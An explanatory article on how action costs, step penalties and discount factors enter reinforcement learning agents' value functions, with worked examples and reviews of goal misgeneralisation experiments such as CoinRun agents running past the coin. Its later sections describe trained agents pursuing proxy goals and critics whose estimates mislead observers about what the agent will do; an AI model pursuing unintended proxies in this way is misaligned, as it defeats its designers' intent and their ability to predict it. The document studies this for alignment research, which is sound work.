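# How action costs shape what learned agents value

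## What does it mean for an agent to value a goal less because it is costly?

An action cost is the energy, time, computation, or reward that an agent gives up by acting. A rat spends effort climbing a barrier to reach food, a delivery robot uses battery charge, and a chess program uses computing time for every move it looks ahead. These costs affect what agents do, since it usually makes sense to choose whichever of two equally good rewards takes less to reach. Their effect on how an agent values the reward itself is less obvious. An agent may value a costly goal as highly as ever and simply choose not to pursue it now. Or bearing the cost many times may lead the agent to value the goal less, or more, even after the cost has fallen.

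The question applies to animals, people and artificial agents. Most of the terms used to discuss it come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

### Rewards, costs and values

The agent is the thing that learns and makes decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects from a given point onwards, net of penalties and possibly discounted for delay. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Most methods do this by learning a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a state, or from an action taken in a state.

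*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, distinguishes reward from value by time scale. Reward measures how good a state is immediately, while value measures how good it is in the long run, so a state with low reward can still have a high value if good states tend to follow it. An agent that learns these values uses them to choose its actions, so anything that affects the values, including costs, also affects its behaviour.

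Designers usually represent costs as negative rewards. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and loses a little on each step for jerky motion. They also describe a maze in which the agent receives −1 for every step before it escapes. Reaching the exit in the maze earns no reward and is worthwhile only because the penalties stop there, so it makes little sense to ask what the exit is worth apart from the cost.

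In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents moved through small mazes and received +1 for reaching a particular coloured shape and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Before discounting, reaching a shape two steps away gives a return of 0.9, and reaching the same shape eight steps away gives 0.3. The reward for the shape is +1 in both mazes, but a value function estimates the return. Much of the difficulty of this topic arises because an agent can learn to predict returns well without storing the reward and the step penalties as separate quantities.

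People who write planning software tend to minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the two as interchangeable because changing the sign of every number leaves the problem the same. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that this holds for any objective that is linear in the step-by-step costs. They still prefer costs that stand for something physical, such as time or energy, because designers tend to adjust invented rewards until the agent behaves as they intended. An agent learns from a penalty of 0.5 per step in the same way whether the number represents real battery drain or was only added to make the agent hurry.

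Delay can act as a cost even when nobody has set a penalty. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of an online textbook on computational agents, interprets the 0.9 as either a one-in-ten chance that the agent leaves the game at any step or a preference for getting rewards sooner.

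Agents also differ in where their values come from. A cached value is stored from past experience, and only further experience can change it. A planning agent instead computes the value of a course of action when it has to choose, using a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews decades of experiments on this difference in animals and people. In the classic test, called devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unpalatable, and the rat then gets the lever again with no food coming out. The rat presses less if it considers what the lever leads to, but keeps pressing if it relies on a value stored when the food was good. Planning is more flexible than caching but takes more computation, which is itself an action cost. Dolan and Dayan treat the two as ends of a spectrum,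 and many of the people in the experiments they review behaved like a mixture.

### Choice, net value and standing valuation

"The agent values A more than B" can mean that the agent chooses A when both are available. It can also mean that A has a higher net value, which is what a goal is worth to the agent minus the cost of reaching it from where the agent is. Or it can mean that A has a higher standing valuation, which is how much the agent favours a goal when all the options cost the same. An observer sees only the choice and has to infer the net value and standing valuation.

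A small example shows how these differ. Goal A gives a reward of 10 and is 2 steps away, while goal B gives a reward of 12 and is 8 steps away. Each step has an action cost of 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Layout | Net value of A | Net value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 steps away, B 8 steps away | 10 − 1 = 9 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Both 2 steps away | 10 − 1 = 9 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

In the original layout, the agent correctly takes A. That choice alone doesn't show that the agent values B less, because an agent that values B at its full 12 would also take A. If we move B so that both goals are 2 steps away, an agent that was only counting the cost switches to B, but an agent with a cost-discounted valuation, meaning a lasting valuation that past cost has lowered, may still take A.

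Suppose the agent has lowered its value for each goal by the past cost of reaching it, so that it values A at 9 and B at 8. With both goals now 2 steps away, it subtracts the current cost of 1 from each, gets 8 and 7, and chooses A. It is still counting the long walk to B, which it no longer has to make. The reduction has to be fairly large to change the choice. If the agent values A correctly at 10 and B at 11 instead of 12, it still chooses B, and an observer who saw only that choice would conclude that past cost had no effect.

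In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue against defining what an agent values by its behaviour alone. They define a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and they state that preference without mentioning the environment. The environment limits which histories can happen, and behaviour results from the agent pursuing its preferences within those limits. On this account, moving B changes the agent's best policy but not its goal.

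Their definition includes actions in a history, so reaching B after eight steps and reaching B after two are different histories. An agent can prefer the shorter one without changing how much it values B. Comparing standing valuations therefore requires comparing histories with equal action costs in which the agent reaches different goals.

Even infants seem to make this kind of inference. Liu, Ullman and colleagues, in *What's worth the effort*, showed ten-month-olds an agent that approached two objects equally often, although one took a costlier action to reach. The infants inferred that the agent preferred the costlier object. In the example above, an agent 8 steps from B and 2 steps from A would choose them equally often if the reward for B were 13, since both would then net 9. That reward is an indifference point, the level of cost or reward at which an agent picks two options equally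 often. An observer who knows the step cost can infer from it that the agent values B 3 more than A. The inference depends on the agent weighing costs sensibly, because the indifference point also moves if past costs have distorted the agent's valuations.

Real agents rarely switch cleanly from one goal to the other, so experimenters measure how often they choose each. Brown and Young put each trained agent into 100 mazes for every pair of objects and counted how often it reached each object first. They then gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If the net values in the example were the scores, the agent would choose A about 73% of the time in the original layout and B about 88% of the time once both were close. Such scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often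 in roughly 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back from the fitting. That is some reason to think a trained agent can have something like a standing valuation, even for pairs of objects it never had to choose between in training.

### Four things that past cost could do

Cost may affect which of two goals an agent chooses without changing how highly it rates either one. The agent keeps its rating of each goal separate from the cost of reaching it, and subtracts the cost each time it chooses. If it has been passing over goal B only because B is far away, it switches to B at the first opportunity once B moves close enough. A planning agent with accurate ratings of both goals behaves this way.

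Cached values may instead include the cost, whose effect then fades with new experience. Suppose the agent stores one number for setting out towards each goal, 9 for A and 8 for B. If somebody moves B so that each trip to it now returns 11, the move alone doesn't change the stored numbers, and the agent keeps choosing A. If it occasionally tries B and moves B's stored value a tenth of the way towards each new result, that value rises from 8 to 8.3, 8.57, 8.81 and 9.03, so the agent starts to prefer B after the fourth trip.

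This depends on the agent trying B at all. An agent that always takes the option with the best current estimate can keep an outdated value for B indefinitely, because it doesn't find out that B's cost has fallen. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar problem in grid navigation. In one task, a learner that always followed its best estimate found the lowest cost from the starting point, but it didn't learn correct values for the whole grid in any of 100 runs. A learner that moved randomly nine times out of ten learned every value correctly in every run.

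A third possibility is that cost lastingly lowers the standing valuation, so that the agent takes A even after many visits to B at the new, lower cost. This is harder to explain than a stale cached value, because an agent that keeps visiting B and keeps learning should raise its estimate towards the true return. The simplest possible explanation is that the agent has stopped learning. Many networks no longer update after training, so for them it makes little practical difference whether the lowered valuation would fade with experience.

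Finally, cost may raise the standing valuation, so that the agent comes to favour B because B was hard to get. When B moves closer, this agent takes B, but so does an agent for which cost affects only choice. Cutting B's payoff to 10, and making sure the agent knows, would distinguish the two. With payoffs and distances equal, an agent that only counts costs has no preference, while one that has come to value the costly goal more still heads for B.

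| What past cost has done | First choice once both are 2 steps away | Choice after many visits to both |
|---|---|---|
| Affected choice only | B | B |
| Entered cached values | A | B |
| Lastingly lowered the standing valuation of B (by more than 2) | A | A |
| Raised the standing valuation of B | B | B |

A real agent could do several of the things in the table at once, for example by planning its route with a good model while relying on an outdated rating of what lies at the end. A quick switch to B also doesn't prove that an agent plans. Brown and Young's agents saw a picture of the whole maze and met a new maze in every episode, so in principle they could have learned from experience alone that nearer shapes bring higher returns, and applied that immediately when someone moved a shape.

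### Why the difference matters for AI alignment

Researchers mostly have to predict what an AI system will pursue from what it did in training and testing, where particular costs applied. Suppose a system always chose goal A over goal B, which takes more steps to reach. If cost affected only its choices and not how much it valued B, then reducing the cost of each step, say by giving it faster tools or more computing time, could lead it to pursue B for the first time. If past cost also lowered how much it values B, it might still neglect B after the same change, even if its designers expected it to pursue B.

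The second case would be a form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. Brown and Young study it because developers train today's leading AI systems in several stages, and earlier stages may leave traces. They trained 96 agents in mazes on one goal and then on another, and found that values for features of the first goal persisted after the second round of training, even when those features had no part in the new goal. Every agent received the same penalty per step, though, so the persistence came from which goals the agents had trained on, and the experiment didn't test whether a difference in action cost would leave a similar trace.

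## How do action costs enter a learned value function?

In Brown and Young's mazes, each step that missed the target reduced the reward by 0.1. Designers can also penalize forceful movements more heavily, penalize the agent for looking at its surroundings, or set no penalty and use a discount factor to reduce the value of later rewards. Agents that learn under different penalties may make the same choices until the rewards grow or a path gets shorter, and then choose differently.

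### Charges for steps, movements and observations

A fixed penalty per step is the simplest case. Suppose a goal pays a reward r and lies d steps away, and each step costs c. Without discounting, the return from setting out is

r − c × d

so every step takes off the same amount, whatever the goal is worth. In the two-goal example, where c is 0.5, goal A (reward 10, 2 steps) comes to 9 and goal B (reward 12, 8 steps) comes to 8.

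A fixed penalty treats a gentle movement and a violent one alike. In simulated robots, designers often use a penalty that grows with the size of the action, typically a constant k times the square of the force a that the controller applies:

reward at each step = task reward − k × a²

If a push of size a costs ka², one push of size 2 costs 4k while two pushes of size 1 cost 2k, so on this term alone the robot does best by moving slowly towards its goal. If each step also costs c, there is a best speed. As a toy model, suppose each push moves the robot by its own size, so that covering a distance D in T steps takes T pushes of size D/T. The total cost is then kD²/T + cT, which is lowest when T = D√(k/c), where it equals 2D√(kc). A robot that has learned the best speed therefore incurs a fixed cost of 2√(kc) per unit of distance, which is set indirectly by the choice of k and c.

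Designers can also assign a cost to one particular action. *Options Discovery with Budgeted Reinforcement Learning* (Léon and Denoyer, 2016) used a simulated spacecraft that earns 100 points for landing and loses 0.3 each time it fires its main engine. The fuel cost in the agent's value function depends on how well the agent flies. An agent that fires the engine 100 times loses 30 points, and one that fires it 40 times loses 12, so they learn different values for the same landing.

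Most agents see the state of their environment for free. Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were interested in applications such as automated chemistry, where a measurement can be slow and expensive. At each step their agents choose an action and also whether to measure its result. The environment subtracts the price of any measurement from that step's reward, so the return is

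Σ γᵗ × [R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ)]

where γ is the discount factor, R is the ordinary reward at step t, and C is the price of measuring, or zero if the agent doesn't measure. An agent that skips a measurement sees its previous one again, with a flag to mark it as out of date.

They tested this on CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 for each of up to 200 steps. When measurements carried no penalty, the agent took one at every step. When each measurement subtracted 0.3 from the reward, it measured on every other step and still kept the pole up for all 200. The median of its best returns was 170.10, about equal to the full reward of 200 minus 30 for 100 measurements.

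Action costs of 0.1 and 0.2 produced the same alternating pattern because an agent with no memory could act on old information for only one step at a time. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the return by about 20 points but didn't change how often the agent looked, so an observer could not have worked out the cost from the agent's choices alone.

Léon and Denoyer also penalized observations, but gave their agent a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. They subtracted λ from the reward each time the agent requested an observation. With λ at 0.5, the agent scored 199.7 out of 200 on CartPole while observing on only 6% of steps.

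### Discounting as a cost of time

With a discount factor γ, a reward r that the agent will collect d steps from now counts as

γᵈ × r

Discounting removes a fixed fraction of the remaining value with each extra step, whereas a step penalty subtracts a fixed amount. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that if every goal gives a reward of 1, discounting always makes nearer goals more valuable, so an agent that sets its own goals by value keeps picking the nearest one it can reach. He regards this as a flaw and proposes that the agent instead pursue goals that it expects to turn out better than its current estimates, so that a goal loses its appeal once the agent has mastered it.

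Many designers use a discount factor and a step penalty together. The value of a goal d steps away is then

γᵈ × r − c × (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

The second term is the sum of d penalties, each counting slightly less than the one before. With γ at 0.95 and c at 0.5, the eight penalties on the way to B add up to 3.37 instead of 4. Discounting reduces late costs as well as late rewards, so it can encourage an agent to put off a high-cost stretch of a journey.

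### How learning carries costs back from the goal

A learner doesn't start out with these totals. It has to build them up from single steps, and a common way to do that is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the update in two lines:

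δ = R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here V(s) is the estimate for the state the agent has just left, V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached, and R(s, a) is the reward or penalty for the action in between. The prediction error δ measures how much better the step turned out than the agent estimated. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects. Q-learning, a widely used variant, stores a value for each action in each state and uses the value of the best next action in place of V(s′).

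The route to A has one square between the start and the goal. Every estimate begins at 0 except the goal's, which begins at 10. The learning rate is 1, the step cost is 0.5, and there is no discounting. On the first trip, the agent moves to the middle square, whose estimate is still 0, so the start's estimate drops to 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The agent then reaches the goal, and the middle square's estimate rises to 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. On the second trip, the start's estimate becomes 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, which is correct. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no step cost, the middle square's estimate would settle at 9.5 and the start's at 9.03.

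The route to B takes longer to learn because the reward moves back only one square per trip. The estimate for the start falls by 0.5 on each of the first seven trips, to −3.5, because the costs affect it before the reward does. On the eighth trip it jumps to 8. A learner that stopped trying B before then would never learn that the route has a positive value. Algorithms that pass rewards back over several steps at once shorten this delay.

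Georgiev and colleagues prove that the estimates become exact after a finite number of updates if the environment has no randomness, the learning rate is 1, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The learned value of B at the start is 8, and the reward and the action costs can't be recovered from that number alone. At a cost of 0.5 per step, a reward of 12 that takes eight steps to reach gives a value of 8, and so does a reward of 9 that takes two.

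### When a step cost and a delay give different answers

With the original rewards, an agent that loses 0.5 per step and an agent that discounts by 0.95 have nearly the same values for A and B. The two agents' values differ when both rewards are ten times larger.

| Rewards for A and B | What makes distance costly | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | Step cost of 0.5 | 9 | 8 | A |
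| 10 and 12 | Discount factor of 0.95 | 9.03 | 7.96 | A |
| 100 and 120 | Step cost of 0.5 | 99 | 116 | B |
| 100 and 120 | Discount factor of 0.95 | 90.25 | 79.61 | A |

The agent with the step cost chooses A because B's reward is only 2 larger, while the 6 extra steps to reach B add a cost of 3. B becomes the better choice if both rewards are multiplied by more than 1.5, or if the rewards stay the same and the step cost falls below 1/3.

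The discounting agent prefers A whenever 10γ² is greater than 12γ⁸, which simplifies to γ⁶ < 10/12 and holds for any discount factor below about 0.970. Multiplying both rewards by the same factor doesn't change their ratio, so an agent below that threshold keeps choosing A however large the rewards become. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would choose B, which would be worth 11.07 compared with 9.80 for A.

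A researcher could therefore test which kind of agent they have by scaling up the rewards and seeing whether it switches. The agent would have to learn the new rewards first, because a trained network can't respond to a larger reward until it has some evidence of it. People's choices about effort may not follow either formula.

The two agents also differ on very distant goals. If B were 30 steps away, the step costs would bring its value to −3, and an agent that could stay put for free would do better not to go. The discounting agent would still value the trip at 2.58, because discounting alone can make a positive reward very small but never negative.

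### The argument for undiscounted costs

Georgiev and colleagues argue that robots with a goal to reach shouldn't discount future costs. Their "truecost" is the sum of the costs the robot actually incurs, and it stops growing when the robot reaches the goal. They object that a discount factor usually corresponds to nothing in the engineering problem and that using one can make it optimal never to reach the goal.

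In one example, an agent stands at position 0 on a line and its goal is at position 5. Each move takes it one position left or right, and a wall stops it from going below 0. An action taken at position x costs x + 1, so the walk to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If the agent instead pushes against the wall at position 0 forever, each push costs 1 and the total cost is infinite.

Discounting makes that infinite cost finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing against the wall forever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the walk costs about 11.4, so the best discounted policy is to stay at the wall. Staying is best for any factor below about 0.916. At 0.95, the wall costs 20 and the walk about 13.1, so the best policy is to walk to the goal.

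Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent can reach its goal but could also go round in a loop, then some combination of step costs and discount factor makes the best discounted policy miss the goal. The proof does not show that such combinations are common, and a designer could try to avoid them by choosing a discount factor close to 1. They accept that this may work, but they see it as tuning, with no guarantee that it will work on the next problem.

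For a robot that repeats its task forever, the undiscounted total would also be infinite, so they consider minimising the average cost per step and adding a bonus for each arrival. If the bonus is too small, the robot may keep circling in a low-cost area. If it is too large, a shorter but higher-cost route can become best because the robot collects the bonus more often. They work out the range of bonuses for which the lowest-cost route for a single trip remains the best.

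These proofs cover deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result. Georgiev and colleagues write that they are still extending their results on costs and rewards, and on single and repeated trips, to stochastic environments, where the result can vary. In their experiments with a robot that moved as commanded 99% of the time, Q-learning failed to find the correct costs for every position in the larger grids, even with up to 10,000 practice episodes, although with some settings it found the correct cost from the starting point. This is evidence that undiscounted costs can be hard to learn, but it leaves open whether the agent should minimise them.

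Undiscounted totals can also fail when outcomes are uncertain. If every route carries a small risk that the robot gets stuck forever and keeps incurring costs, then every route has an infinite expected cost, and comparing totals can't show which is best. In other cases, the discount factor represents a real feature of the task, such as the chance that it will continue for another step. The argument for undiscounted costs seems strongest for a robot with a definite goal that it can reliably reach, and weaker for an agent whose task might end at any time.

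### Keeping a goal's worth separate from its cost

Planning software often stores the worth of each goal and the cost of each action as separate numbers. Keeping them separate is especially useful when an agent can't achieve all its goals. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, a NASA paper, gives the examples of scheduling telescopes such as Hubble and planning experiments for a Mars rover. Planners at the time reported failure unless they could achieve every goal, but a rover needs to choose a subset of goals that fits its time and resources.

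*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) defines the problem with a utility for each state, a cost for each action and a limit on total cost. The planner looks for the plan with the highest utility within the limit. It never subtracts cost from utility, so the two don't need the same units. If each trip can reach only one goal and the trip to B costs 4, a planner with a budget of 3 takes A. With a budget of 4 it takes B, which has higher utility, even though B's utility minus its cost is lower than A's. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) also separates utility from cost. It scores a plan by the facts that are true at its end and records action costs in another function.

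Other planners have no fixed budget and do subtract costs. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the utility of a plan as

sum of the utilities of the goals it achieves − total cost of its actions

They then show how to convert this into a problem that contains only costs. At the end of the converted plan, the planner must go through every goal in turn. Collecting an achieved goal costs nothing, while forgoing a missed goal costs its full utility. In the two-goal example, going to A costs 1 for the steps and 12 for missing B, a total of 13. Going to B costs 4 plus 10, a total of 14. The planner therefore goes to A, as it would if it compared utility minus cost, which is 9 for A and 8 for B.

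The conversion works well in practice. On one set of competition problems, the best cost-only planner that Keyder and Geffner tried solved 78 of the converted problems, while the competition winner solved 71 of the originals. Everything in the converted problem is a cost, but the planner can still change the distance to B without changing the 12.

Learning agents can keep a similar separation. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent learns the weights w. It also learns its successor features ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it expects if it takes an action and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is then

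Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

which means multiplying each expected total by its weight and adding up the results. For the two-goal example without discounting, three features are enough.

| | Reaching A | Reaching B | Steps taken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 12 | −0.5 | |
| Expected total on the way to A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Expected total on the way to B | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The agent can store one set of expected totals for each policy it knows. When the weights change, it recalculates each policy's value and follows whichever now looks best. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as the best stored policy if the stored values are accurate. If those values can be wrong by up to ε, the agent could do worse than the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 4 when the discount factor γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1.

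The separation depends on the choice of features. A designer could also use the net reward as the only feature, and the agent would then again have a single number for each option.

### What happens when the costly goal moves closer

When B moves from 8 steps away to 2, its net value rises to 11, and a planner that knows about the move goes there on its next trip. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is easy for an agent with a model. The move changes only a small part of the model, but an agent that relies on cached values has to correct all the many values that depend on that part.

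The planner still has to detect that B has moved, and recalculating takes time. In *Situated Planning with Soft Goals*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues study planners that must plan while time passes. In one of their examples, a planner has time to finish only one of two partial plans. The first is certain to produce a plan that costs 15. The second has a 50% chance of producing a plan that costs 5, but if it fails, the planner incurs a cost of 100. The first is the better choice because the second costs 52.5 on average. If the planner already has a plan that costs 20 to fall back on, the second option's average cost drops to 12.5, which makes it the better choice.

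In the two-goal example, switching to B gains 2. If standing still costs 0.5 per step, an agent that needs more than four steps to work out the new plan would have done better to go straight to A.

A learner with cached values has to experience the change, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it needs four visits, as before. Its estimate for B after n visits is

11 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ

At a learning rate of 0.5 one visit is enough, and at 0.01 it takes 41.

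These figures apply when each visit corrects the starting estimate using the full return from the trip. The one-step temporal-difference update is slower. The first square on the way to B still has a value of 8.5, learned when B was seven steps beyond it. On the first trip after the move, subtracting the action cost of 0.5 from that value gives 8, the same as the old estimate for the start, so that estimate doesn't change. Only the estimate for the square next to B improves on that trip. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs twelve trips before it values B above 9.

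The agent can replay experience instead of making most of those trips. Russek and colleagues describe Dyna, a method in which the agent updates its values between real steps, using remembered experience or steps generated from a learned model. After one real trip along the new route, eleven replays of the same two steps would bring the estimate past 9, as long as the agent didn't also replay its memories of the old route.

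An agent with successor features adapts faster to a change in step cost than to a change in B's location. If the step cost falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the agent knows it, the agent changes one weight, computes values of 9.8 for A and 11.2 for B, and switches to B without making another trip. If B moves closer instead, the weights are still right, but the expected number of steps is wrong until the agent relearns it. Russek and colleagues describe the same limitation in the successor representation, an earlier method that stores how often the agent expects to visit each state. An agent using that method adjusts immediately when rewards change, but not when the routes between places change.

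If the agent learns from full trips with a learning rate of 0.1, its expected number of steps to B falls from 8 to 7.4, 6.86, 6.37 and then 5.94. It therefore prefers B after four visits, just as the learner that stores one number does. Its weight for reaching B stays at 12, and only its estimate of the distance is out of date.

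## Does training make agents prefer goals that are cheap to reach?

An agent that starts with no preference between two goals can learn to favour the one that is easier to reach, because it finds that goal earlier, reaches it more often and loses less on failed attempts. This can happen without the designer intending it, even when steps carry no penalty.

### Cheap goals get more practice

Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor, with A 2 steps to the left of the start and B 8 steps to the right. An untrained agent steps left or right at random until it reaches one of them. It reaches A first in 80% of episodes and B first in 20%, because the chance of reaching one end first is proportional to the distance to the other end. Before learning anything, the agent collects A's reward four times as often as B's, so an algorithm that strengthens whatever led to a reward has four times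 as many chances to strengthen moves towards A as moves towards B.

The imbalance then reinforces itself. If the extra practice leads the agent to step left 60% of the time instead of 50%, the share of episodes that end at B falls from 20% to about 2%.

Later in training, a typical value learner takes the option it rates higher and only occasionally chooses at random. If it chooses at random in 10% of episodes, it tries the worse-looking of two goals, B, in about 5%. A learner that needs four visits to discover that B has moved closer will therefore need 80 episodes on average, and about 43% of such learners will have made fewer than four visits by then. A learner that never chooses at random won't make those visits.

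Chance errors make this worse, because only some of them get corrected. If good luck makes the agent overrate B, it goes back and finds out, but if bad luck makes it underrate B, it stays away and the error remains. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Goals with high action costs are especially exposed to this effect, because each failed trip is a larger loss.

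The agents in the coin and maze experiments below learned by a different method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. This doesn't remove the problem. Take a simple agent that chooses B with probability p and follows the exact gradient of its expected return. Each update changes its log-odds of choosing B in proportion to

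p × (1 − p) × (value of B − value of A)

When p is 0.5, the first two factors multiply to 0.25. If earlier training has pushed p down to 0.01, they multiply to 0.0099, so the agent shifts towards B about 25 times more slowly, however clear it is that B is now better. Such an agent can go on for a long time choosing the goal that used to be easier to reach, without storing a low value for B anywhere.

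In both cases enough experience of B at its new cost would remove the preference, but the preference itself keeps that experience rare.

### Penalties can teach an agent to stay put

In the continuous version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Reaching the flag at the top usually adds 100 to the agent's reward, and each push subtracts 0.1 times the square of its force. An agent that has never reached the flag has only received penalties. A thousand steps at full force give it a total of −100, while a thousand steps with the engine off give it 0, so its experience favours leaving the engine off. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's GEP-PG method (2018) avoids this problem by first exploring without regard to reward, then training the reward learner on the results.

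Penalties of this kind also affect which goals an agent gives up on. Early in training, an agent often fails to reach its target. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and that a failed attempt takes as many steps as a successful one. With the usual rewards of 10 for A and 12 for B, and a penalty of 0.5 per step, an attempt at A is worth 10p − 1 on average and an attempt at B is worth 12p − 4. If staying put carries no penalty, attempting A is better than staying put once p exceeds 10%, but attempting B is better only once p exceeds 33%. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time therefore does best to keep practising A and avoid B. Without practice, it may never become skilled at reaching B, even though a skilled agent would earn 8 from every trip there.

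A penalty on effort can teach an agent not to set out at all, but this trap depends on the agent being able to avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The agents that Brown and Young trained couldn't, because the penalty of 0.1 per step applied even to steps into a wall. An agent that never found the goal would lose 20 points over a 200-step episode before discounting, or about 2 with the discount factor of 0.95 that they used. This kind of penalty on time teaches an agent to hurry towards whatever ends the episode.

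### Early goals can crowd out later ones

If an agent first learns goals that are easy to reach, they may also affect how it learns those that are harder to reach. Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model of this, called latent policy gradients. In its simplest form, the model gives each visual feature a value, such as one for red and one for cross-shaped, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed target, then stops.

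Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red cross as well | Trained on the red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, red already supplies half of the value that the new goal needs. Training adds only the missing 0.5 and splits it between red and cross. The cross therefore ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, while the diamond keeps all of its value. If the agent now sees both objects, it rates the red diamond at 1.25 and the red cross at 1, so it prefers its old goal to its newer one.

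The model has no term for cost. But if a cheap goal resembles a costly one and the agent learns it first, the same arithmetic would give the cheap goal an advantage that remains even when the costs are equal. More practice on the costly goal alone wouldn't remove this advantage, because that goal's value has already reached its target and the agent has nothing more to learn from it. The agent would need episodes in which it has to choose between the two goals. Of the ways training could favour cheap goals, this is the closest to a lasting cost-discounted valuation.

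### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, using Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. These are the best-known experiments on what trained agents come to pursue, but they were not designed to study action costs.

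In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

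A similar experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. An agent that had always found the cheese in the upper right corner during training still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

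Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to adopt a substitute goal, or proxy, when the proxy correlates with reward in training and is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features or because it is denser, giving the agent feedback more often. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Density could lead agents to prefer goals that are easy to reach, because an agent encounters a nearby goal more often and so gets more feedback about it.

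This behaviour doesn't look like a preference for goals that take fewer steps to reach, however. A coin in the middle of a level is usually closer than the far end, so an agent with that preference would have stopped for the coin instead of running past it. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, which made keys scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The extra keys earned no reward, and collecting them lowered the discounted return by delaying the rewards from the chests. In both games, the agents took extra steps to reach things that had been useful in training.

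Langosco and colleagues studied PPO agents with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. They found that in CoinRun the two had learned different proxies, with the critic valuing a location and the actor moving in a particular direction. Someone who used the critic's estimates to find out what the agent valued could therefore be misled about what it would do.

### Putting the rare cases into training

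When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in tests, and higher percentages helped further. In the maze, enlarging the region where the cheese could appear also helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few levels can matter so much and proposes a way to find them. Suppose an agent always goes to A. In 99% of its training levels, B is 8 steps away, so A is the right choice. In the other 1%, both goals are 2 steps away, and the agent loses 2 points by choosing A. Its average loss is only 0.02 points. If training stops once the agent is within 0.05 points of the best possible average, the agent can finish training and still always go to A.

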